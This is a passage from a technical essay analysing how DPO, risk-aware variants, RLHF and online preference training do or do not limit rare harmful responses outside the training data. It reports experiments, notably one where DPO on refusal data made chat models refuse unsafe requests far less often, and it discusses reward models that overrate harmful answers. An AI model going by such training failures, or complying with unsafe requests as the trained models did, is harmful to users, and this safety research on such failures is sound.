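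CVaR does not fix this. The derivation of Ra-DPO moves a minus sign from outside Φ to inside it, which is harmless for an average but swaps the two tails for CVaR. If Φ averages over the tokens that training has suppressed most, it leaves out the raised token and the penalty is still 0.051. If Φ averages over the tokens that training has raised most, the raised token makes up only a ten-thousandth of the worst 1%, because tokens are weighted by the reference model's probabilities. The penalty is then 0.050, slightly less than the plain average.

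Other next-token terms would react much more. At the same prefix, the reverse KL, which weights tokens by the policy's own probabilities, is 0.49 nats, about ten times as much, and the chi-squared divergence is about 2,500. A developer can compute both exactly at any prefix in the data because the vocabulary is finite.

Next-token terms are computed at data prefixes, so however strict they are, they cannot control what follows the first token that departs from the data. The probability of an unseen response is the product of three factors: the probability of the prefix it shares with some data response, the probability of the first departing token, and the probability of everything after that token. Next-token terms involve only the first two factors.

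Suppose an answer to the bath question in the data starts "Scrub the stain with baking soda", and the dangerous answer starts "Scrub the stain with a mixture of". The two first differ at the token "a". Suppose also that the reference model gives "a" a probability of 10% at that point, and that the dangerous text follows it once in 10,000 times. A next-token term can keep "a" near 10%. But the policy could make the dangerous text certain to follow "a" without changing either Ra-DPO loss, since no prefix in the data contains "with a". Once a response has reached "Scrub the stain with", the probability of harm through "a" would then rise from 1 in 100,000 to almost 1 in 10.

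A long response has many such branches, so even a policy that exactly matches the reference model at every prefix in the data will almost always leave the data through one of them. The upper bound on total unseen harm is therefore close to one.

The limit is useful when the departing token separates safe answers from harmful ones. Suppose every response in the data to a dangerous request starts with "I", as in "I can't help with that", and the reference model starts with "Sure" once in 1,000 times. A term that keeps "Sure" at that level also keeps the combined probability of all harmful answers starting with "Sure" at or below 1 in 1,000, whatever words follow, but it does not limit harmful answers that start with "I".

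### What Ra-DPO's experiments measured

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* treats drift itself as the risk, because a model that moves far from its reference model may lose reasoning ability. The researchers trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews, and two Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues. They tracked sequential KL along the preferred and rejected responses, as well as reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the preferred response higher.

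On the film reviews, the first version of Ra-DPO matched or beat TDPO's accuracy with less drift. On the dialogues, the second version nearly always had higher accuracy and lower drift than TDPO. When the researchers repeated a dialogue experiment with three random seeds, Ra-DPO's accuracy was steadier than TDPO's but only comparable in level, and its drift stayed low. Both measures use responses from the dataset, so neither would detect a change in the responses a policy writes outside it.

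One test did use generated text. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for comparing chat models, the second version of Ra-DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.7% against a GPT-4 preview model, compared with 44.7% for DPO. An open assistant model with 12 billion parameters judged the answers. The test used Pythia models of at most 2.8 billion parameters, which are unlikely to write better answers than GPT-4 more than half the time, so these figures are better evidence of how the training methods rank than of absolute quality.

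None of these experiments counted harmful responses. According to an appendix, Ra-DPO may not be fully effective against harmful or toxic content, and risk-awareness should be added to methods that model harm separately from the reward.

### Sampled-response terms

In risk-averse RLHF, Chaudhary and colleagues apply CVaR to the policy's own output by training on the lowest-scoring answers in each batch. A fixed reward model scores the answers, and PPO updates the policy. They start with the full batch and a model already fine-tuned on good examples, because a model needs to encounter successful answers before it can learn from its failures. Training then gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring fraction α of each batch. With a batch of 100 and α = 0.2, the number of answers in each update falls from 100 to 20.

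Such a term can account for a harmful answer even if no preference pair contains it. The table applies one term of each kind to the three policies from the earlier example, with scores of 1 for W, 0 for L and −100 for H. In the next-token column, each response is a single token.

| Policy | Probability of H | Worst DPO loss over pairs | Next-token forward KL | CVaR of sampled responses, α = 10% |
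|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.604 | 0.33 | −10 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.604 | 2.46 | −100 |
| C | 0 | 0.604 | infinite | 0.09 |

Only the last column ranks the policies by harm. The forward KL penalizes B, but it is infinite for C, which never gives the harmful response. This kind of drift penalty penalizes removing a harmful token more heavily than promoting it.

Liu and colleagues use a smoother version of the same idea. They sample several responses to each prompt and subtract β log(π/π_ref) from each response's reward. A small network predicts a threshold for each prompt, and only responses whose adjusted reward is below it are penalized. The penalty is the shortfall divided by α, so at α = 10% a one-point shortfall gives a ten-point penalty. Training adjusts the threshold until about a fraction α of the responses fall below it.

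Their results also show that models with similar average safety can differ much more in their worst responses. They trained separate copies of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, by risk-averse RLHF at different values of α, and measured safety with a model that scores harm (higher is safer). Over the worst 80% of responses, the copy trained at α = 0.9, which is close to ordinary average training, averaged 8.74, and the copy trained at α = 0.1 averaged 9.14. Over the worst 20%, the averages were 5.57 and 8.48. The same harm model supplied the training signal, so part of this gap may reflect peculiarities in how it scores responses. Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model as a judge, but they reported win rates against their own method instead of tail averages.

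The worst 20% of responses is also a much larger group than one response in a thousand. The smallest α in the main training runs was 0.1, which covers the worst 10%, and a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 makes up only 1% of that tail. If no sample in a batch contains the answer, the update has no direct information about it.

The score must also reflect the harm. Suppose the reward model gives the toxic mixture 0.9, close to its score for a sound answer. The mixture then never falls into the worst-scoring share, and CVaR training acts instead on clumsy answers that score lower. A reward model fitted only to the original pairs could easily make this mistake, since those pairs don't determine its score for an unseen response. Chaudhary and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, already had reward or harm models for their tasks.

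Scoring errors also matter more as α shrinks. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, explain that CVaR gives an outcome in the tail up to 1/α times the weight it has in an average, which magnifies a mistake about that outcome by the same factor. They study a learner that gets a fresh comparison for each sequence of actions it produces, while an adversary reverses some of the labels. The part of their error bound that comes from reversed labels grows in proportion to 1/α, and the main part that remains when no labels are reversed grows in proportion to 1/√α. Lowering α from 100% to 1% multiplies the first part by 100 and the second by 10.

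New comparisons can supply the missing score. In each round, Zhao and colleagues' original algorithm collects a preference between two sequences that its current policies have just generated. Ra-DPO takes its nested risk measure from that setting but does not use the sampling.

The reverse KL penalty in RLHF is computed on sampled responses and needs no judgement of harm. If the policy has raised the probability of the toxic mixture response from one in a million to one in a thousand, log(π/π_ref) is 6.9, and at β = 0.1 each sample of it carries a penalty of 0.69. An excellent answer that had become a thousand times more likely would carry the same penalty. Because the penalty holds the policy near the reference model, it protects against harm only to the extent that the reference model is safe.

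### The corrected claim

The phrase "whatever risk term is added" is accurate for margin terms but needs an exception for next-token terms. If a policy's probabilities can vary freely, no function of the margins in a fixed set of preference pairs bounds the probability of an unseen harmful response. A strict enough next-token term can bound the probability of the first token where a response departs from the data. It therefore also bounds the combined probability of all responses that depart at that point with that token, but it cannot bound the share of them that are harmful.

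The claim does not cover risk terms computed on sampled responses, because these terms depend on the probabilities of whole responses, including unseen ones. If a developer adds such a term, training is no longer purely offline. The developer also needs samples that contain the harm and a score that identifies it.

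## Experiments on what offline training does to unseen responses

The main reply to the proofs is that networks generalise. All responses share the same parameters, so training on a comparison that a careless answer lost should also make the model less likely to give similar careless answers that nobody labelled. Training also starts at the reference model, so it may never come near the bad minimisers.

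### Unseen responses hold nearly all the probability

A preference-trained model has to generalise, because almost everything it writes is missing from its training pairs. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the total probability of the responses missing from a sample. For n responses to a prompt drawn from μ, the estimate is the number that occur exactly once, divided by n. If one more response is drawn, it is new only if it occurs once among all n + 1 draws. Because the order of the draws is arbitrary, the probability of this equals the expected share of the n + 1 responses that occur exactly once.

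If 1,000 paragraph-length answers to the bath question are all different, as they almost certainly would be, the estimate is 100%. Stock replies lower the estimate, so if 600 of 1,000 replies to a dangerous request are the same one-line refusal and the other 400 are all different, it is 40%. A real preference dataset has no responses for most of the prompts that users will type later.

The scaling argument does not constrain the total probability of unseen responses. For long answers, this total is close to one before training and stays there. How training divides it between safe and harmful responses is what matters in practice.

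Offline training affects this division. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the best and worst available responses to the UltraFeedback prompts. The model's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2, which grades newly generated answers, rose from 12.7 to 36.5. The paper also contains a theorem, similar to Kim and colleagues' result, that a gradient step leaves responses outside the support of the data unchanged. If that held for real networks, training on so few responses could hardly have improved the new answers.

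Starting at the reference model gives limited protection, because training can still move the model far from it. Song and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise forum posts and measured how far one pass of DPO moved it. The reverse KL reached 44.9 nats on summaries of at most 53 tokens, or nearly one nat per token.

### When a fall on both responses helps

Several groups noticed in 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one. This can happen because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Song and colleagues argue that the drop can be useful because, if the data contain only mediocre responses, a good policy should give all of them less often and move towards better responses that the data lack.

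One experiment used 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 numbers, with a true reward that was a weighted sum of those numbers. The 10,000 preference pairs covered only 50 of the responses, and the best response was among the other 50. During DPO training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell, while that of the unseen best response rose. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model gave the same pattern.

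By design, the reward in this experiment depends on the features in the same simple way for all responses, and the 50 responses in the data differ along all 16 feature directions, so the comparisons can determine every weight. Preference data for a chat model may lack this variation in the features that matter for safety. If no pair contrasts an answer that would produce toxic gas if followed with one that wouldn't, the labels provide no direct information about how much that feature matters.

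Song and colleagues then removed the shared features by using 500 unrelated responses with random rewards. The data covered half of them, and the average probability of the other half rose during DPO training, although nothing in the data indicated whether those responses were good. The direction of this shift depends on the set-up, however. In the model from the earlier three-response example, which has one adjustable score per response, gradient descent from equal scores can only take probability from the uncovered half. The changes to the covered scores sum to zero, but probability depends on the exponential of the score, so the covered half gains overall. The reported rise must therefore come from a different starting point, optimiser or formula for the probabilities.

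### From "No" to "Yes"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses over training, even though the loss decreases. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

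The exact string of a long response has so little probability that losing some of it does not matter in itself. The loss reflects a wider shift in probability across responses, but it is hard to find out where the probability went. Razin and colleagues therefore began with single-token answers, for which the whole distribution is visible. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and one pair of tokens. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its largest fall, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

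| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and variants; also a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; also variants of "no" |
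| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; also variants of "sure" |

The largest fall in the table is harmless, because Llama moved from "Yes" to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. The harmful shifts occurred when the two tokens in the pair had similar meanings. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made it say "Yes".

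Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, or the fine-tuning stage before DPO. With one prompt and one token per answer, no other example or token can interfere. Razin and colleagues also got similar results without the earlier fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO.

Their explanation starts with how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token has its own list, the unembedding, and its score is the inner product of the two. A DPO step on a single-token pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the score of any other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

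A made-up example with two dimensions shows how this can favour the opposite answer. Let the unembeddings be (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No" and (−1.5, 1) for "Never", so that "Never" is a stronger form of "No". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction (0.5, −1), which is away from "Never" but also towards "Yes". Each unit of movement raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5, lowers that of "No" by 0.5 and lowers that of "Never" by 1.75. If the model starts at 5% for "Yes", 85% for "No" and 10% for "Never", then after four units it gives "Yes" 76% of the time and "No" 24%. The loss still falls as intended, because the odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 8.5 to about 1,260.

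For longer answers, the hidden embeddings along the whole response matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from a simplified model in which training can adjust each hidden embedding directly. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖².

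The first term measures how much pushing the rejected response down also pushes the preferred response down. The second measures how much the upward push on the preferred response reinforces itself. A high score therefore predicts a fall in the preferred response's probability.

The paper tested the score by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback by it, taking sets of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and training a model on each set. Without exception, the higher a set scored, the more probability its preferred responses lost. On the lowest-scoring sets, the preferred responses gained probability. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor a comparison of only their last hidden embeddings was similarly predictive.

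A developer can compute the score before training, but it predicts only whether the preferred response will lose probability. Razin and colleagues say it is difficult to describe in general which long responses gain probability instead.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Their largest experiment tested refusals of unsafe requests, where good and bad outcomes are easy to tell apart. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more of these requests, though both already refused most of them. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, the model wrote two responses and another model judged whether each was a refusal. They labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. They trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

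Both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts because the models were already fairly cautious. DPO training then lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on the test prompts. The labels didn't take helpfulness into account, so the drops didn't come from trading safety for helpfulness.

The models themselves generated the responses used for offline training, so μ matched π_ref, which is the favourable case in much of the theory. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, which contain no information about compliance, the refusal rate fell about as much as it did with the full dataset. It also fell when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

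This is direct evidence against relying on generalisation for safety, but the harm was not rare. The models already failed to refuse 19.5% and 25.6% of the time, and training raised these rates to 45.2% and 66.6%, increases by factors of 2.3 and 2.6. Some of the pairs included a non-refusal as the rejected response. The experiment shows that a common kind of bad response can become much more common, but we can't infer from it whether the probability of a one-in-a-million response would rise by a similar factor, a larger one or not at all.

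Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusal rates by filtering the data. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length because long rejected responses tend to have high scores. Training on those pairs raised refusal rates above their starting values. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred responses also prevented the fall, though it increased refusals less.

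Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, so the filter tends to keep comparisons that show the model what to avoid. This works when the data contain examples of the harm, but if no response in the dataset recommends the toxic mixture, there is no pair to keep that shows the model to avoid it.

### The squeezing effect

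Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different mechanism, which arises when training pushes down a response that was already unlikely. In the same model with one adjustable score per output, a gradient step of size η that lowers an output's log-probability subtracts η from that output's score. The step also adds η times each output's current probability to that output's score, including the one being pushed down, so the most likely output gets the largest increase.

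Suppose four outputs have probabilities of 90%, 8%, 1% and 1%, and a training step of size 2 pushes down the last one. The new probabilities are about 98.1%, 1.7%, 0.18% and 0.02%. The second and third outputs lose most of their probability even though the step didn't target them, and the first output gains it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, for this kind of model, the output pushed down loses probability and the most likely of the others gains. The remaining outputs usually lose probability too, especially when the distribution is already concentrated.

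DPO also pushes the preferred response up, and at a prefix that both responses share, the two redistributions cancel. This is why the score of H stayed constant in the earlier three-response example. After the responses diverge, the prefixes of the rejected response receive only the downward push, so squeezing can occur there.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many other texts, including rephrasings of both responses. All of these log-probabilities fell during DPO, but they fell faster for rephrasings of the rejected response than for rephrasings of the preferred one, so the preference carried over to wordings that were not in the data. This is the best evidence here for the reply to the proofs. If a dangerous answer is the rejected response in a pair,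 reworded versions of it tend to lose probability too, which the scaling argument alone does not guarantee.

To find out where the probability went, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token after each prefix of the preferred response. The sum of these values over a response rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. They suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why models trained with DPO for too long start repeating phrases. The measurement uses only prefixes of the preferred response, so it does not show which complete responses the model would write.

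Squeezing would usually make rare harm rarer, since it takes probability from unlikely outputs. It becomes dangerous when the model's most likely output at some point is harmful. But squeezing can't be the whole explanation, because in the one-token experiments "No" was already OLMo-1B's most likely answer, and pushing down "Never" should therefore have raised its probability. Instead, the probability of "No" fell to 0.01. The overlap between token unembeddings, which an analysis with independent scores leaves out, evidently mattered more.

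Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT rated this model's answers better than those of a model trained in the usual way 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. With safety data, this method would mean first training the model to give the harmful answers. Their tests measured general quality, so the effect on harm is unknown.

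Later work has extended the analysis to other systems. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same effect in models that take both images and text, and traces it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that already have low probability under the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that machine unlearning and some forms of reinforcement learning lower the probability of responses in the same way as DPO, so they share this problem.

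### Changing the loss and the data

If training tends to lower the probabilities of both responses, a small change to the loss can oppose this. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1. The scaling argument then no longer holds, because halving the probabilities of both responses reduces the expression inside σ by β(1 − f) log 2, which raises the loss.

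At β = 0.1 and f = 0.95, the modified loss differs only slightly between policies A and B from the earlier example. It is 0.607 for A and 0.612 for B, which gives the harmful response 89% of the time. At f = 0.5, the gap widens to 0.053. The loss is lower for the safer policy, but only because it favours policies that make W and L likely, so it would penalise an excellent unseen answer in the same way.

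Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B and confirmed that displacement also occurs on pairs held out from training. In 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs, a small parameter change that made the rejected response more likely would also have made the preferred one more likely. Lowering the probability of the rejected response therefore tends to lower that of the preferred one too.

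A value of f just below 1 limited the fall with little loss of reward accuracy. Perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability, was 4.5 on held-out preferred responses at f = 0.95, compared with 19.0 for ordinary DPO. Smaller values raised the preferred responses' probability further but made the model worse at ranking pairs.

One failed run is directly relevant to the proofs. With f = 1.05, lowering both probabilities by the same factor reduces the loss, however far they have already fallen. Llama 3-8B trained this way soon produced unreadable text. Evidently the network could move a long way in the direction that the scaling argument describes once doing so reduced the loss even slightly. In ordinary DPO, where f = 1, moving in that direction doesn't change the loss, so the outcome depends on the side effects of training.

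Displacement can occur without reducing average quality. On MT-Bench, a test of chat ability scored out of ten, ordinary DPO raised Llama's score from 5.64 to 6.51 even though preferred responses became less likely. The best fixed value of f gave 6.74. These results are compatible with Song and colleagues' account, in which some of the lost probability goes to better answers. But a benchmark average could also rise while a rare kind of answer became more dangerous.

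Pan and colleagues' results on data composition have the same limitation. They sorted responses into five quality levels and varied either the preferred or the rejected response in each pair. On UltraFeedback, improving the preferred response from low to best quality raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best response was always preferred, varying the rejected response gave scores between 33.6 and 36.5. They conclude that the quality of rejected responses has a limited effect.

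That conclusion does not carry over to safety data. In the refusal experiment, the results depended heavily on whether the rejected response was another refusal or a harmful answer. Results also depend on the measure of success. All the mixtures that Pan and colleagues built from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, improved the AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered the score on a test of following exact instructions from 74.3 to between 66.5 and 72.7.

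Some evidence also suggests that rejected responses matter most outside the training distribution. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of the DPO update that makes preferred responses more likely from the part that makes rejected ones less likely. Lowering rejected responses had no clear effect on the model's final behaviour on familiar data, but it did shape behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training. It may help DPO generalise better than plain fine-tuning. If so, the part of the update that causes squeezing also accounts for much of DPO's effect on unseen responses. Kim and colleagues observed a related effect, where raising one preferred response also raised responses with similar meanings, and updates from different pairs interfered with one another. They suggest this interference may also cause displacement.

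### Newer models and rarer responses

The refusal results date from 2024 and come from models with two and eight billion parameters, which are far weaker than those in use in 2026. They are evidence that the failure can happen, but the size of the drop may not apply to current models. Researchers still consider displacement a problem. *LeanPO* (2025) describes it in models that interpret video and argues that repetitive footage makes it worse. In September 2026, both *Suan* (2026) and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) presented it as a weakness of DPO and related methods. These two papers describe it as background to new methods, which is weaker evidence than repeating the refusal experiment on a recent model would be.

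Repeating the experiment on a current model could still miss very rare harm if it only counted harmful responses. Suppose training raises the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a million to one in 10,000. More than a third of the time, a test that samples 10,000 responses would still find no dangerous answers. Counting works for large shifts such as Llama's fall from 74.4% to 33.4%, which can be detected with a few hundred responses.

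Ren and Sutherland's method of following chosen texts can track much smaller probabilities than sampling can, because a model gives the exact log-probability of any string. A developer could write several versions of the toxic recipe and compare their probabilities before and after training, even if each started far below one in a million. Again, though, nearly every long response is unique. The probability of harm is a sum over every wording of the advice, and the developer can check only the wordings someone thought to write down.

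## Sampling from the model during training

In offline training, the developer can't see which responses have gained the probability that others lost until someone tests the finished model. In on-policy training, a harmful answer that becomes common will show up in the samples. What happens next depends on whether the developer uses the samples unlabelled to estimate the reverse KL, scores them with a reward model fitted to the old pairs, or sends them to a labeller for new comparisons.

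### Three uses of a sample

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which Song and colleagues propose, uses samples without labels. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of offline preference pairs and compute the DPO loss on them.
2. Draw some prompts and let the current policy write responses to them.
3. Compute log(π/π_ref) for each new response. The average of these values estimates the reverse KL.
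4. Update the model to reduce the DPO loss plus λ times the reverse KL, where λ is a weight the developer chooses.

In the experiments, the policy writes two responses to each prompt. The KL part of the update lowers whichever response's probability has risen more relative to the reference model and raises the other's.

In the W, L, H example, this is enough to distinguish policies A and B, which have the same DPO loss but reverse KLs of 0.23 and 3.78 nats. Policy B produces H in 89 of 100 samples, and each of those samples has a log-ratio of log(0.89/0.01), or about 4.5.

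But the KL term doesn't push the policy to remove H. Of all the policies that make W ten times as likely as L, the one with the smallest reverse KL produces H 1.3% of the time, slightly more than the reference model's 1%. HyPO therefore tends to keep a harmful response near its starting probability.

In RLHF, a reward model r̂, already fitted to the offline pairs, scores each response sampled from the policy π, and the developer subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the score. PPO or a similar algorithm then raises the probability of responses with high totals and lowers that of the rest, and the cycle repeats. Although the responses are new, all the information in the scores about which responses are good or bad comes from the offline pairs.

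Online DPO collects new comparisons during training. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the current model writes two responses to a prompt, a labeller picks the better one, and the model takes one DPO step on that pair before the next prompt. Constant human labelling would cost too much, so they use a larger language model as the labeller. They show it each pair in both orders and average its answers, because such models tend to favour the response in one position.

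The DPO loss can be used unchanged on responses sampled from the model during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO does not depend on how the responses were generated, but also that it has no theoretical guarantee linking a lower loss to a higher expected reward.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a variant in which the model writes K responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest and lowest scorers form the pair. This helps with rare harm if the reward model scores the harm low, because sixteen responses are about eight times as likely as two to include a given rare answer, and the lowest scorer always enters the pair. But if that reward model was fitted offline, the new labels contain no more information about harm than the scores in RLHF do.

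### What bounded rewards add

Song and colleagues attribute the better guarantee from sampling to the size of the rewards, since RLHF and DPO have the same optimum in theory. Developers routinely clip or normalise the output of RLHF's separate reward model, so it is reasonable to assume that every score lies between −R′ and R′. Offline training does not cap DPO's implicit reward in this way. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail without a cap.

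With the cap, they prove that the reverse KL of the RLHF policy is at most 2R′/β. The formula for the optimal policy gives

log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = r̂(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

The first term on the right is at most R′/β. Z(x) is the average of exp(r̂/β) over responses from the reference model, so it is at least exp(−R′/β), and −log Z(x) is also at most R′/β. Adding the two gives the bound.

Because this argument bounds the log-ratio of every response, not just the average, no response can become more than exp(2R′/β) times as likely as under the reference model. Summing over all harmful responses shows that their total probability can grow by at most the same factor, whatever their wording and whether or not the preference data contain any of them. No pairwise loss on a fixed dataset gives such a bound.

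At common settings the bound is too loose to be useful. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 485 million, so the bound allows a one-in-a-million answer to become nearly certain. With β = 1 the factor is 7.4, and the same answer could reach at most 7.4 in a million. But the same limit applies to excellent answers, so the policy will not improve much on its reference model. The bound holds for the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, which PPO only approximates.

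Song and colleagues use the KL limit to weaken the coverage condition in their guarantee. The shortfall is at most a constant times C√ε, as in their guarantee for DPO, but ε is now the reward model's average squared error. C is now the largest ratio π/π_ref among only those policies whose reverse KL from the reference model is at most 2R′/β, so it is never larger than DPO's C and may be much smaller.

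For language models, C can still be enormous, because a modest KL allows a very large ratio on a rare response. A policy within 20 nats of the reference model could raise a response's probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 9%. Song and colleagues are aware of this and assume that C is reasonably small. The limit on individual ratios gives a better figure for the exact RLHF policy, 485 million in the example, but multiplying √ε by that number still guarantees little.

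A matching theorem covers a version of HyPO that keeps the policy's reverse KL below 2R′/β. The practical algorithm replaces that limit with a KL penalty weighted by λ, because nobody knows the right R′. HyPO also lacks the limit on individual ratios, because it still uses the implicit reward.

### How coverage improves between rounds

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the data, but in online training the data change with the policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this affects the number of comparisons needed. In each round of its version of online DPO, the latest policy writes a batch of n pairs of responses, a labeller compares each pair according to the Bradley-Terry model, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch, with the original reference model still in the loss.

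The analysis assumes that the log-ratio of a policy to the reference model is a weighted sum of d known features of the response, up to a constant for each prompt. Learning the target policy π* then means learning its weights. The distance between the current weights and the target's is r, and the largest distance considered is R. The coverage coefficient C(r) compares how much the features vary under π* with how much they vary under the worst policy within distance r of π*. C(r) is at most e^(2r), so coverage improves quickly as the policy gets closer to π*.

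If we ignore constants, logarithms and the dependence on d, the distance after a round is about √(C(r)/n), where r is the distance before the round. The table applies this formula to a policy that starts at distance 5, with n = 100,000 comparisons per round and C(r) at its upper limit.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 0.47 |
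| 2 | 0.47 | 2.6 | 0.0051 |
| 3 | 0.0051 | 1.01 | 0.0032 |

The first batch comes from a poor source and gives a rough estimate. The second comes from a policy near the target, so each comparison is as informative as thousands of the earlier ones. Three rounds use 300,000 comparisons, while the same formula gives about 2.2 billion for a single offline batch from the starting policy to get as close.

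Kim, Yun and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method limited to pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach distance ε, whatever loss it uses. Here C stands for C(R). Online DPO needs the larger of C·log(R/ε) and R²/ε² comparisons in total, again up to constants and logarithms. The first amount comes from batches of size C over a logarithmic number of rounds. The second is the number ordinarily needed for precision and does not depend on coverage, so poor coverage no longer multiplies it. The first batch must still be of order C, so online DPO still needs many comparisons when the starting model rarely writes informative responses.

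Under these assumptions, if no feature vector is longer than 1 and the weights are within ε of the target's, every response, however rare, has a probability within a factor of e^(2ε) of its probability under π*. For ε = 0.1, that factor is 1.22. The bound applies even to responses that no policy ever sampled, because they share features with the sampled ones.

Rarity matters again because of another assumption, that responses from π* vary by at least some amount λ in every feature direction (a different λ from HyPO's weight). The required number of comparisons is proportional to 1/λ. Suppose a single feature separates answers that produce toxic gas from those that don't, and π* gives such answers once in a million times. The variance along that feature is then at most about four millionths, so 1/λ is at least 250,000. Learning the weight of a feature that appears only in rare responses therefore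 takes many samples, even if coverage is otherwise good.

Some iterative methods replace the reference model with the latest policy after each round. Kim, Yun and colleagues show that K rounds of reward maximisation then give a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(K·r/β), which is equivalent to dividing β by K. After many rounds the policy gives only its highest-scoring response. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the factor by which a response's probability can increase goes from e²⁰ after one round to e¹⁰⁰ after five. If the reward model overrates a harmful answer, each round amplifies the error.

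### Comparisons of trained models

Guo and colleagues found large gains from online DPO. They started from a small PaLM 2 model, used a large one as the labeller, and had people compare the best online and offline models on three tasks.

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Offline DPO preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising forum posts (TL;DR) | 63.7% | 7.7% | 28.6% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 20.2% | 21.2% |
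| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 3.8% | 35.9% |

On the summaries, offline DPO improved at first and then declined sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. However, the offline model learned from human labels on another model's responses, while the online model learned from a strong language model's labels on its own responses, so some of the gain could come from the change of labeller.

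Kim, Yun and colleagues removed that difference by using one reward model to label all the data on the same summarisation task. The offline run made five passes over the data from the online run's first round. The online model improved over five rounds, while the offline one soon levelled off and then got worse. In a chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score started at 32.0 and rose to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 after successive online rounds. Three offline passes reached 41.3, a gain more than two-thirds as large as the online model's. The offline model also scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, with 57.2 against 55.5.

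In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a setting where online methods get no additional information about what people prefer, which could otherwise explain why they perform better. A large "golden" preference model stood in for human judgement and relabelled four datasets. The offline policies trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, the researchers fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to label new samples. Both groups used the IPO loss.

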